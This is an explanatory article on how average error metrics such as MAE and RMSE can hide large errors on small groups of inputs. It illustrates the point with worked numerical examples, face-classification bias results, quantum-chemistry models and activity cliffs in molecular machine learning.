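# How average error metrics (MAE and RMSE) hide localized failures in machine-learning models

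## What MAE and RMSE measure, and why a low average is taken for reliability

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root-mean-square error (RMSE) are two standard measures of how well a model predicts numbers. Each condenses the model's errors on a set of test cases into one average. Researchers report them for models that forecast temperatures, estimate how strongly a drug molecule binds to its target, or compute the forces between atoms. Readers often take a low value as a sign that the model is reliable, and sometimes it is. But a model that is nearly right on most inputs and badly wrong on a small, identifiable group of them can have much the same average as a model with small errors everywhere.

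A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction, such as tomorrow's temperature. Machine-learning developers collect cases with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit those answers. A good fit on these cases proves little, because a flexible model can memorize them. Developers therefore hold back part of the data as a test set, train the model on the rest, and measure its errors on the test set. They usually divide the data at random so that both parts have the same mix of cases, apart from chance differences. A common rule of thumb, according to the online textbook from mlr-org, a machine-learning software group, is to use two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing. If the training set is too small, the tested model is worse than the final one would be, and if the test set is too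 small, the estimate of the model's error is noisy.

### The three measures

For n test cases with true values yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ, the error on case i is ŷᵢ − yᵢ. Writing ȳ for the mean of the true values, the definitions are:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²]

R² = 1 − Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Suppose a model forecasts the noon temperature, in °C, on five days.

| Day | True value | Prediction | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
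|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 11 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 12 | 11 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 18 | 20 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| Friday | 20 | 16 | −4 | 4 | 16 |

The absolute errors add up to 8, so the MAE is 1.6 °C. The squared errors add up to 22, so their mean is 4.4 and the RMSE is about 2.1 °C. Predicting the five-day mean of 15 °C every day would give squared errors totaling 68, so R² is 1 − 22/68, or about 0.68. Without absolute values or squares, errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, and the average error would be only −0.4 °C.

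MAE and RMSE are both in the units of the data, so they are easy to read as a typical error, as Hodson (2022) notes in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*. RMSE is always at least as large as MAE, and it gives more weight to large errors. In the table, Friday accounts for half of the total absolute error but nearly three quarters of the total squared error.

R² has no units. It equals 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the mean, and less than 0 for a model that does worse. The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out by age 15, used a score of this kind, with the average of the training data as its baseline. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that the best scores among the contest's 160 entries were 0.23 for material hardship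 and 0.03 for layoffs.

### Accuracy on average and reliability

None of the five days in the table had an error equal to the MAE of 1.6 °C. On Friday, the forecast was off by 4 °C. For someone whose plans could tolerate an error of 2 °C, the model was good enough on the other four days but failed on Friday. A reader who sees only the MAE can't tell that the model failed on one of the days, or which day it was.

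Standards bodies define accuracy and reliability separately. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses international definitions in which accuracy is closeness to the true values, while reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. Reliability therefore depends on what the user requires. A model that predicts numbers is reliable to the degree that each prediction a user acts on, not only the average one, is accurate enough for that use.

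Researchers who study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, make the same distinction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring consistency by running every task several times, computing the success rate p for each, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has a consistency of 1, while an agent that solves every task on half of its attempts has a consistency of 0, although both have an accuracy of 50%. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent because it fails on the same ones every time.

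In practice, a model with a better average may also be more consistent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the computations in published papers. The agent with the highest average score over five runs was also the most consistent.

### Why the average became the usual proxy

Research funders had a practical reason to want a single number. In 1966 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Such promises came to little, and DARPA needed to know whether the field had made any progress at all. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it responded in the late 1980s with the Common Task Framework, under which it made the data for a concrete problem public and scored the resulting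 models on unseen data. Today's benchmarks, with fixed metrics and public leaderboards, follow the same plan, and a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best previous score.

Average scores have a good record of ranking models. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that the order of popular image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agrees with their order on the bigger ImageNet, and that ImageNet's order carries over well to many other datasets. The order held even on ImageNot, which researchers filled with noisy web data to make it as different from ImageNet as possible. When another team rebuilt ImageNet following the original collection method, models kept their ranks but performed about 11 to 14% worse, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. A lower average error is therefore good evidence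 that one model beats another, but weaker evidence of how large its errors will be on new data. Hardt adds that rankings are less stable on benchmarks that pool many tasks for language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

A second reason for the habit is that developers commonly train models by minimizing squared or absolute error. Hodson explains why they do. If the errors are independent and all follow the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution with spread σ, the probability density of observing yᵢ is proportional to exp[−(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/2σ²]. The logarithm of the product of these densities over all cases is a constant minus Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/2σ², so the parameters that make the data most probable are those that give the smallest sum of squared errors, and therefore the smallest RMSE. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails, |yᵢ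 − ŷᵢ| replaces the square, and the same steps lead to the smallest MAE. Hodson concludes that neither measure is better in general, and traces the argument between their supporters back to the eighteenth century.

Overall averages also take relatively few cases to estimate. If a model's absolute errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the standard error of its MAE on n independent cases is 2/√n, which is 0.1 °C for 400 cases and 0.02 °C for 10,000. A group that makes up 1% of the inputs would supply about four of the 400 cases, and with the same spread its own MAE would have a standard error of 1 °C. Even overall averages need a reasonable number of cases to distinguish models with similar scores. The Fragile Families data covered 4,242 families, and the organizers had to divide them into training, leaderboard and evaluation sets. When researchers repeatedly resampled the evaluation set,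 the winning model for school grades changed in more than half of the draws.

Finally, a shared measure lets readers compare papers. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) surveyed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of the 208 papers that summarized forecasts by an average score, 177 used squared error or its root and 51 used absolute error; some used both. Comparing papers works only if they all compute the score the same way. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the language model LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, because two groups ran the test with different software.

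### The argument from expected cost

People use averages partly out of habit and convenience, but there is also an argument for them from decision theory, which is correct when its conditions hold.

A power company might buy electricity a day ahead based on a forecast of demand and pay a penalty of c euros for every megawatt-hour of error in either direction. One forecast then costs c|ŷ − y|, and n forecasts cost c · n · MAE. Halving the MAE halves the bill, and the model with the lowest MAE is the cheapest to use. If the penalty is instead c times the square of the error, the bill is c · n · RMSE², and the company should pick the model with the lowest RMSE. In either case, a few bad forecasts are no reason to choose a different model, because the metric already counts each error in proportion to its penalty.

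In Gneiting's general form, a loss function L(a, o) measures the monetary or societal loss from taking action a, such as issuing a forecast, when the outcome is o. A decision-maker who wants to minimize expected loss chooses the action with the smallest average loss over the possible outcomes.

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the empirical error, the average over the test set, from the expected error, the average over the whole population that the test set samples. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test data had no influence on the model, the test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. So if the harm an error causes is proportional to its size or its square, and future inputs resemble the test set, a decision-maker should minimize the average.

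Everything then turns on three assumptions: the cost rule, the mix of inputs, and the independent use of each prediction.

An error metric has to match the consequences of the errors. An energy planner may lose far more from a blackout than from a temporary surplus of power, which makes overestimating sunshine worse than underestimating it, but MAE treats both alike. Consequences can also jump at a threshold, as when a small error moves a patient from one treatment to another. A simulation by Gneiting shows how a mismatch between forecast and metric can distort a comparison. A "statistician" who knows the process behind a volatile asset price forecasts its true mean every day, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days the statistician has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. The mean minimizes expected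 squared error, whereas the median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this skewed distribution the median is less than half the mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who issues the median gets an MAE of 0.86, lower than either. The pessimist beat the statistician on MAE because the metric suits forecasts of the median and the statistician forecast the mean, not because the errors were averaged.

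An overall average error depends on the mix of inputs because it is a weighted sum. If a share w₁ of the test cases belongs to group 1, a share w₂ to group 2, and so on, then MAE = w₁ · MAE₁ + w₂ · MAE₂ + … A user whose cases come in different proportions will therefore get a different average from the same model. A random split keeps the proportions of the collected data, which may differ from those the model meets in use. NIST therefore asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

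Independent use means that people act on each prediction separately, so the total harm is the sum of the harm from each error. This condition concerns how predictions are used, so it can fail even when the test cases were drawn independently. In a long simulation, for example, the model's outputs become its next inputs, and one bad value can spoil every later prediction.

### The 2023 criticism in *Science*

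Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) brought objections to average-only reporting to a wide audience in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*. They grant that aggregate metrics are useful "at a glance" and make comparison simple, but argue that these metrics make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Accuracy in this task is also an average, with each correct label scored as 1 and each wrong one as 0. The test set contained the faces of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Face++, a Chinese program tested in April and May 2017, labelled 90% of them correctly. It mislabelled 34.5% of the darker-skinned women and 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Across the three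 programs, darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and between 61% and 72% of the errors.

The overall figure also depended on who was in the test set. Face++ erred on 4.7% of lighter-skinned and 16.5% of darker-skinned faces. Adience, an earlier collection of face photographs, is 86.2% lighter-skinned. With that mix, the same two error rates would average about 6% instead of 10%.

These numbers are for products from 2017. A repeat of the test, which Biometric Update covered in *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, found significant improvements, but several leading programs still misclassified darker-skinned women at least 20% of the time.

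Burnell and colleagues also describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six found. Outsiders can rarely look for such patterns because researchers seldom publish results for individual cases. A 2018 analysis found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Burnell and colleagues blame page limits, a culture of competing for the top score, and researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems.

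The article proposes that researchers break results down by features likely to affect performance, and that benchmark designers vary those features systematically and label them. It also recommends publishing the result for every test case, with enough information about each case for others to run their own analyses. It notes that labelling is laborious, and that anyone who divides a test set into small pieces will find some that look bad by chance. To reduce that risk, it recommends large test sets, corrections for multiple comparisons and, where possible, choosing the features in advance.

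Three years later, the tools for sharing results on individual cases exist, but the practice is only partly established. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items, but reports that evaluators routinely discard such data once they have computed the aggregate score. Batzner and colleagues' repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Its records must include aggregate results, but the file of results for individual cases is optional.

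## How a few large errors disappear into an average

Simple arithmetic shows how large a failure an average can hide. Take a model whose error has size b on a share p of the inputs and a smaller size a on all the others. Its two averages are

MAE = (1 − p)a + pb

RMSE = √[(1 − p)a² + pb²]

The first formula is the same as a + p(b − a), so the failing inputs raise the MAE by only p times their extra error, b − a. If one input in a hundred fails, the MAE rises by a hundredth of the extra error. The many inputs that the model predicts well dilute a localized failure, meaning large errors on a small, identifiable part of the inputs.

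Suppose we test two models on the same 1,000 inputs. Model A has an error of 0.15 on every input. Model B has an error of 0.1 on 990 inputs and an error of 1 on the other ten. B's absolute errors add up to 99 + 10 = 109, and its squared errors to 9.9 + 10 = 19.9, which gives an MAE of 0.109 and an RMSE of 0.141. The last row of the table shows the effect of increasing the ten large errors from 1 to 5.

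| Model | Errors | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 on all 1,000 inputs | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.1 on 990 inputs, 1 on 10 | 0.109 | 0.141 |
| B with larger failures | 0.1 on 990 inputs, 5 on 10 | 0.149 | 0.510 |

For a user who can't accept an error above 0.5, model A works on every input and model B fails on ten, yet B has the lower MAE and RMSE. If those ten errors are each 5, more than thirty times A's largest error, B still has a slightly lower MAE, but its RMSE is higher than A's.

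RMSE also dilutes rare failures, though less severely. When ten of the 1,000 inputs fail, B has the lower MAE as long as the error on each is below 5.1, and the lower RMSE as long as it is below about 1.1. If only one input fails, those limits rise to 50.1 and about 3.5. The limits grow roughly as 1/p for MAE and 1/√p for RMSE, where p is the fraction of inputs that fail. Neither limit depends on the number of test inputs, so a larger test set makes the average more precise without making the failures more visible in it. A million inputs with the same 1% of failures would produce the same two scores.

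### What a low average guarantees

An average limits how many errors can be large. If a share s of the errors are of size t or more, they contribute at least s · t to the MAE, so s can be at most MAE/t. By the same argument with squared errors, s is at most (RMSE/t)². The average also limits the largest error. For n predictions, the absolute errors add up to n · MAE and the squared errors to n · RMSE², so no single error can exceed n · MAE or √n · RMSE.

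For model B in its milder form, the MAE limits the share of errors that are 1 or more to 10.9%, and the RMSE limits it to 2%. The actual share is 1%. The largest error is 1, but the upper bound is 109 from the MAE and about 4.5 from the RMSE. Model A has no error above 0.15, yet its bounds are looser than B's. From the MAE, up to 15% of its errors could be 1 or more, and the largest could be 150. From the RMSE, the limits are 2.25% and about 4.7. Choosing the model with the tighter bounds would therefore mean choosing B, the one that fails.

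The bounds are too loose for most safety purposes. Suppose a user can accept at most one error of size t or more per 1,000 predictions. The average alone guarantees this only if the MAE is at most t/1,000 or the RMSE is at most about t/32. If the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, an RMSE of about t/3.3 would be enough. No proof can tighten the general bounds, because some sets of errors reach them exactly. For example, a model that is perfect on 999 inputs and wrong by t on the last one has an MAE of t/1,000. The bounds also apply only to the inputs in the test set.

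People who treat a low average error as a sign of safety are usually assuming something about the shape of the error distribution, often without saying so. Even if the errors are normally distributed, the MAE alone doesn't show how large the worst ones are. Pernot and Savin (2018), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, worked this out for chemical energies. With normal errors and an MAE of 2 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), the 95th percentile of the absolute errors (the size that 5% of them exceed) can be anywhere from 2 to 5 kcal/mol. It is near 2 if the method is always wrong by about the same amount in the same direction, and near 5 if the errors scatter evenly around zero.

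### The ratio of RMSE to MAE

A reader who has both metrics can learn more than either one shows. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract on ocean forecasts, gives the identity that connects them:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

The ratio RMSE/MAE measures how unequal the errors are in size. It is 1 when all the errors are the same size and reaches its maximum of √n when one of the n cases has all of the error, as Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) point out in the magazine *Eos*. The ratio is about 1.25 for normal errors centred on zero and about 1.41 for errors from a Laplace distribution.

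Mountasir, Lafabregue and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *A Methodology for Graphical Comparison of Regression Models*. One of their models has an MAE of 0.5 and an RMSE of 15.81, and the other has an MAE of 7.86 and an RMSE of 9.88. The first model's MAE is lower by a factor of almost 16, but its RMSE is higher. The second model's RMSE is 1.26 times its MAE, about the ratio that normally distributed errors would give. The first model's RMSE is 31.6 times its MAE, and a single error of 500 among 1,000 otherwise perfect predictions would produce both of its scores. Which model is worse depends on the use. Mountasir and colleagues suggest that a marketing department might accept an occasional wild error for the sake of good overall performance, but that such an error could kill someone in medical diagnosis or autonomous driving.

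The ratio is only a clue, and a failure may barely change it. Model B in its milder form has a ratio of 1.29, just above the value for normally distributed errors, yet one in a hundred of its errors is as large as 1. If the errors were normal with the same RMSE, fewer than one in a hundred billion would be that large. The ratio can also rise when a model gets better. If B's error on the 990 easy inputs fell from 0.1 to 0.05, its ratio would rise to 1.88 with no change in the ten failures. The ratio also contains no information about the direction of the errors. Another pair of models from Mountasir and colleagues has nearly the same MAE (9.02 and 9.34) and RMSE (10.57 and 10.94), although one model consistently underestimates and the other consistently overestimates. Mountasir and colleagues recommend plotting the two models' errors against each other, with one point for each test case.

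A high ratio of RMSE to MAE can also mean that errors grow with the quantity the model predicts. Young, Van Nuland and colleagues (2026) found a mixture of this effect and localized failure in *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features*. They trained models on satellite images and data on climate, soil and land cover to predict the number of species of ectomycorrhizal fungi, which live in partnership with tree roots, in a soil sample. They had about 12,000 samples from Europe and Asia. Their best model had an MAE of 28.29 species and an RMSE of 46.22, a ratio of 1.63. The 10% of samples with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the total absolute error. That share would be 10% if all errors were the same size, about 26% if they followed a normal distribution and about 33% if they followed a Laplace distribution.

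Those samples came mostly from thinly studied places. On average they had 8 other samples within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest, and the model did especially badly in the high Arctic of Siberia. Errors were also larger where the model predicted more species. In a version that used only satellite images, the MAE was 6.7 species in the quarter of samples with the lowest predictions and 71.5 in the quarter with the highest. The tenth of samples with the highest predictions accounted for 1.94 times its proportional share of the error, and the most isolated tenth accounted for 1.67 times its share. The worst samples were still more isolated than the rest when the researchers measured error relative to the number of species, so isolation wasn't just a stand-in for species-rich soil.

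Young and colleagues also report that R² rises from 0.55 to 0.63 when they remove the 2% of predictions with the largest errors, and they conclude that the model is reliable in temperate and well-sampled regions. The increase is weak evidence of reliability in those regions, because removing the largest errors improves any model's score. In a harder test, where they kept training and test samples about 2 km apart, R² fell to about 0.30.

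### The dispute over which metric to report

Researchers in the geosciences have argued about the two metrics since 2005, when Willmott and Matsuura called RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*. They object that RMSE depends on the average size of the errors, how much the sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. In one of their examples, sets of four errors all have an MAE of 2, but the RMSE ranges from 2, when every error is 2, to 4, when one error is 8 and the others are zero. In the *Eos* article, Willmott and two co-authors added that RMSE can rise while MAE falls, and that policymakers who rely on the RMSEs in international climate reports probably underestimate how accurate climate models are. They want scientists to stop reporting RMSE as an average error.

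Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Arguments against avoiding RMSE in the literature*, replied that any single number shows only one aspect of a model's errors. If the errors are normally distributed, they argue, RMSE describes the distribution better, and it separates models better because a few large errors may hardly change MAE. They didn't claim that RMSE is superior in general, and recommended using several metrics together. Their simulation also weakens the complaint about the number of errors. When they drew errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the RMSE was within 5% of 1 in samples of 100 and settled at 1.00 as the samples grew to a million. The highest possible RMSE for a given MAE grows with √n, but the RMSE itself will grow only if larger samples bring in larger errors, as they may when a study expands to a wider region.

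The assumption of normal errors is harder to defend. Chai and Draxler say model errors are likely to be normal, but they also cite a comparison of modelled nitrogen dioxide with satellite measurements in which the ratio of RMSE to MAE ranged from 1.63 to 2.29. Normal errors have a ratio of at most about 1.25, apart from chance variation in small samples.

A reader who is worried about localized failures can use MAE and RMSE together to calculate how much the absolute errors vary, which neither metric reveals alone. Willmott and Matsuura regard RMSE's dependence on this variation as a defect, but it is useful here. Hodson argues that the right metric depends on the error distribution, which settles the choice for someone who wants to find the most probable model. Hodson also argues against reporting both metrics by default, because they overlap, readers have no obvious way to weigh one against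 the other, and the second number may only confuse when the evidence clearly favours one distribution. A reader looking for localized failures doesn't have to weigh them, because the calculation uses both.

Researchers disagree about how to treat very large errors, which may come from faulty measurements rather than from the model. According to Hodson, when the statistician Ronald Fisher made the theoretical case for squared error in 1920, he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice, because real observations include outliers. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* suggests MAE for live forecasts, where bad observations are likely, and possibly RMSE for large samples that have already been checked. Chai and Draxler say it may be justifiable to throw out outliers several orders of magnitude larger than the other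 errors, especially in small samples. That makes sense if a broken sensor produced the outlier, but if the model produced it, throwing it out removes the evidence of the failure.

### Heavy-tailed errors in quantum machine learning

When a few large errors coexist with many tiny ones, MAE and RMSE can rank two methods in opposite orders. Pernot, Huang and Savin (2020), in *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*, found such a case in quantum machine learning, in which models learn to predict the results of quantum-mechanical calculations. They compared two methods of estimating atomization energy, the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. SLATM-L2 is a machine-learning model trained on 1,000 small molecules, and MP2 is an established approximation in quantum chemistry that needs no training. The reference values for 6,211 test molecules came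 from a more accurate method that takes more computation.

| Measure | SLATM-L2 | MP2 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (kcal/mol) | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| RMSE (kcal/mol) | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| 95th percentile of absolute error (kcal/mol) | 4.7 | 3.35 |
| Share of errors below 1 kcal/mol | 65% | 46% |

SLATM-L2 has a slightly lower MAE than MP2 because it is very accurate on most molecules. It has more small errors, but also more errors above about 3 kcal/mol, and its largest error is 27.9 kcal/mol. MP2's errors are close to normally distributed. Pernot and colleagues would choose MP2 if computing time were not a concern, because a user can predict how large its errors are likely to be.

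To find the molecules behind the large errors, they fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to SLATM-L2's errors, and the fit was good. The narrow distribution had a standard deviation of 0.87 kcal/mol and made up 83% of the mixture, while the wide one had a standard deviation of 5.5 kcal/mol. They classed a molecule as an outlier if its error lay more than five of the narrower standard deviations from the centre. This gave 350 outliers, or 6% of the test set. Their summary statistics imply that these molecules account for about 36% of the absolute error and 77% of the squared error.

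Some kinds of molecule were much more likely than others to be among the 6% that were outliers. Molecules with no double bonds or rings were almost never outliers, while up to 12% of those with four were. All twelve test molecules with the formula C₄H₈N₂S were outliers, and the training set contained no molecules with that formula. Missing training data doesn't fully explain the errors, because the model did well on molecules with six double bonds or rings, even though most of their formulas were also absent from the training set.

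Pernot and colleagues then moved the 350 outliers into the training set and retrained the model. On the remaining molecules, the retrained model had an MAE of 0.83 kcal/mol and an RMSE of 1.20, compared with 0.95 and 1.89 when they moved 350 random molecules instead. They take this as a reason to build training sets around the molecules that a model gets wrong, but the comparison overstates the benefit, because moving the outliers also took the hardest cases out of the test set. Deleting the outliers without retraining gave an MAE of 0.85 and the same RMSE of 1.20, so learning from them helped only a little.

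The retraining with random molecules brought the MAE below 1 kcal/mol, which chemists call "chemical accuracy", but about a quarter of the predictions were still off by more than 1 kcal/mol. The errors also became more concentrated. Their kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, rose from 29 to 46, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Anyone who followed only the MAE would have seen the improvement but not the heavier tails.

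These results come from one small, varied set of molecules and one type of model. Pernot and colleagues expected less extreme tails on a larger, more uniform set, but they lacked the data to check.

### Why a median can hide more

Reporting the median error instead of the mean is a natural response to a few extreme errors, but it makes localized failures harder to find. The mean rises with the size of the failure, while the median stays the same however badly a model does on its worst inputs, as long as they make up less than half of the total. Model B's median error is 0.1 whether its ten large errors are 1, 5 or 5 million, so B beats model A, whose median is 0.15, in every case.

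In *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Morrow, Gardner and Deringer (2022) compare two hypothetical interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. One is reasonably accurate everywhere, while the other is excellent on 90% of the test points but poor on the remaining 10%. The uneven potential has a lower median error but a higher MAE and RMSE. Morrow and colleagues consider MAE and RMSE the better guides here, because a potential that fails badly in a physically relevant region isn't valid for simulation, however good it is elsewhere. They advise researchers to plot the whole distribution of errors and not to rely on the median and similar robust statistics alone.

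MAE is enough to reveal the failure in their example because a tenth of the points are affected, but not in model B, where only a hundredth are. The 95th percentile that Pernot and colleagues recommend would not reveal it either. For model B it is 0.1, because 99% of the errors are no larger than that. The 99.5th percentile would be 1, or 5 in the more severe version, but estimating such an extreme percentile takes far more test cases than estimating an average.

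## Why models smooth over sharp local changes: property cliffs in molecules

Nearly every machine-learning model in chemistry assumes that molecules with similar structures have similar properties, which chemists call the similar-property principle. The assumption is usually right, so a model that predicts a new molecule's property from those of similar training molecules gets a low average error. But the assumption is also a well-studied cause of localized failures. The prediction goes wrong at a property cliff, a pair of structurally similar molecules whose measured or computed property differs sharply. When the property is potency against a drug target, chemists call the pair an activity cliff.

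*GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two molecules that differ at only one place, where the first has a CH₂ group and the second has a carbonyl group (C=O). Their potency is measured by the inhibition constant Ki, a concentration that is lower for more potent molecules. The first molecule has a Ki of 4.1 nanomolar and the second 127 nanomolar, so changing one group makes the molecule about 31 times less potent.

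*Exploring QSAR Models for Activity-Cliff Prediction* (Dablander, Hanser and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which adding a hydroxyl group (OH) makes a molecule almost a thousand times better at blocking factor Xa, a blood-clotting enzyme. Such jumps are uncommon. Dablander and colleagues collected pairs of molecules that share a core and differ at a single site, and counted a pair as a cliff if the two molecules' potencies differed at least a hundredfold. Cliffs made up 1.3% of the 35,484 pairs for the dopamine D2 receptor and 8.9% of the 21,292 pairs for factor Xa.

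Cliffs matter more to drug chemists than these percentages suggest. A chemist improving a promising molecule changes it a little at a time and has to choose among close variants. A model that predicts about the same potency for all of them doesn't help with that choice, even if its average error is low.

### The limit on smooth models

To find cliffs automatically, researchers need a measure of how similar two molecules are. The usual measure compares their fingerprints, which record the small substructures each molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of substructures they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 substructures, another has 42 and they share 38, their similarity is 38/(40 + 42 − 38), or about 0.86. The similarity ranges from 0 for fingerprints with nothing in common to 1 for identical fingerprints,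 so 1 minus the similarity can serve as a distance.

A short argument shows why a smooth model must make errors at a cliff. Suppose the model's prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two molecules at distance d have true values y₁ and y₂ that differ by Δ, and the model predicts ŷ₁ and ŷ₂. Going from y₁ to y₂ by way of the two predictions can't be shorter than going directly, so

Δ ≤ |y₁ − ŷ₁| + |ŷ₁ − ŷ₂| + |ŷ₂ − y₂|

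The middle term is at most Ld. The two errors therefore add up to at least Δ − Ld, which means that they can't both be below

(Δ − Ld)/2

Chemists usually put potency on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold difference is 1 log unit. If two molecules at a distance of 0.1 differ tenfold in potency and L is 4, the model's predictions for them can differ by at most 0.4 log units. At least one prediction must then be off by 0.3 log units or more, a factor of two in potency. If the model fits one of the molecules exactly, perhaps because it was in the training data, the error on the other is at least 0.6 log units, a factor of four. If only a few test molecules belong to cliffs, these errors barely change the average.

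The limit disappears only when L reaches Δ/d, which is 10 for this pair. A slope of 10 would change the potency ten-billionfold over the full distance from 0 to 1. Chemists rank cliffs by severity using almost the same ratio, called the structure–activity landscape index. Szostek, Wiśniewski and colleagues (2026), in *De novo design of anticancer 4-thiazolidinone derivatives*, add a tiny constant to d when computing it to avoid dividing by zero.

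The inequality applies only to smooth models, and not all models are smooth. A decision tree's prediction, for example, can jump between two nearly identical molecules. But a jump helps only if it is in the right place, and a few hundred training molecules may contain little evidence about which small changes matter. Jumps in the wrong places add errors on the many pairs of similar molecules whose properties barely differ, so training for a low average error tends to favour smoothness.

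Kim and colleagues' pair is an example of smoothing. They tested Chemprop, a graph neural network that treats a molecule as atoms connected by bonds. The weaker molecule of the pair was in the training set and the stronger one in the test set. Their true values of −log₁₀ Ki, with Ki in nanomolar, are −2.10 and −0.61. Chemprop's internal representations of the two were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means they point in the same direction. It predicted −1.29 for the test molecule, which is close to the midpoint of the two true values and too low by 0.68 log units, a nearly fivefold error in Ki. If it had predicted −1.29 for both molecules, its errors would have been 0.68 and 0.81. These add up to 1.49, the lowest total possible for a model that predicts the same value for both.

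The design of graph networks contributes to the problem because each layer mixes every atom's representation with those of its neighbours, which makes a difference at one atom smaller. Kim and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear network, the difference between two molecules that differ at one atom shrinks in proportion to |λ₂|ᵏ after k layers, where |λ₂| is a number below 1 that depends on how the atoms are connected. If |λ₂| is 0.8, six layers leave about a quarter of the difference.

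Dablander and colleagues used nine models to predict whether pairs of similar molecules were cliffs. The models missed most of the cliffs when they had to predict both potencies, but found many more when they were given the measured potency of one molecule. This fits the inequality, because a smooth model's two predictions can differ by at most Ld, which may be too little for any pair to qualify as a cliff. That limit doesn't apply to the difference between a measured potency and a predicted one.

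### MoleculeACE

van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, built MoleculeACE, which has become the standard test of models on activity cliffs. They took potency measurements for 30 drug targets from ChEMBL, a public database, with between 615 and 3,657 molecules per target. Two molecules count as similar if they score above 0.9 on at least one of three measures: the Tanimoto similarity of the whole molecules, the Tanimoto similarity of their scaffolds, or the similarity of their SMILES strings, which spell out structures as text. A similar pair is a cliff if the potencies differ at least tenfold. Any molecule in at least one such pair is a cliff compound.

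For each target, van Tilborg and colleagues grouped the molecules into five clusters by structure. They put 80% of each cluster in the training set and 20% in the test set, with about the same share of cliff compounds in both. They trained 24 methods on every target and compared each model's RMSE on the whole test set with its RMSE on the cliff compounds. Some methods were neural networks that took molecular graphs or SMILES strings as input, and others were older algorithms applied to fingerprints and other hand-designed descriptions.

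A year later, van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2023) reported in *Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”* that a software bug had mislabelled some cliff pairs, which affected the split. They retrained the models and reached the same conclusions with somewhat different numbers. In the corrected data, cliff compounds make up 9% to 54% of the molecules, depending on the target.

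Models of every type tended to do worse on cliff compounds. The best method on average was a support vector machine (an older algorithm that fits a smooth function) applied to fingerprints. In the corrected results, its cliff RMSE was on average 0.080 log units higher than its overall RMSE, a factor of 1.2 in potency, and up to 0.32 higher on individual targets. The largest gap for any of the older algorithms was 0.52, a factor of more than three. Targets with more training molecules did not have clearly smaller gaps.

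Overall RMSE was nevertheless a good guide to which method would do best on cliffs. Across the methods, the correlation between overall RMSE and cliff RMSE averaged 0.91 per target and was above 0.80 for 27 of the 30 targets. It was consistently high for targets with more than about 1,000 training molecules, and van Tilborg and colleagues conclude that lowering overall RMSE for those targets will also lower cliff RMSE. The correlation was less dependable for small data sets. For the enzyme CLK4, with 731 molecules, methods with similar overall RMSEs had very different cliff RMSEs.

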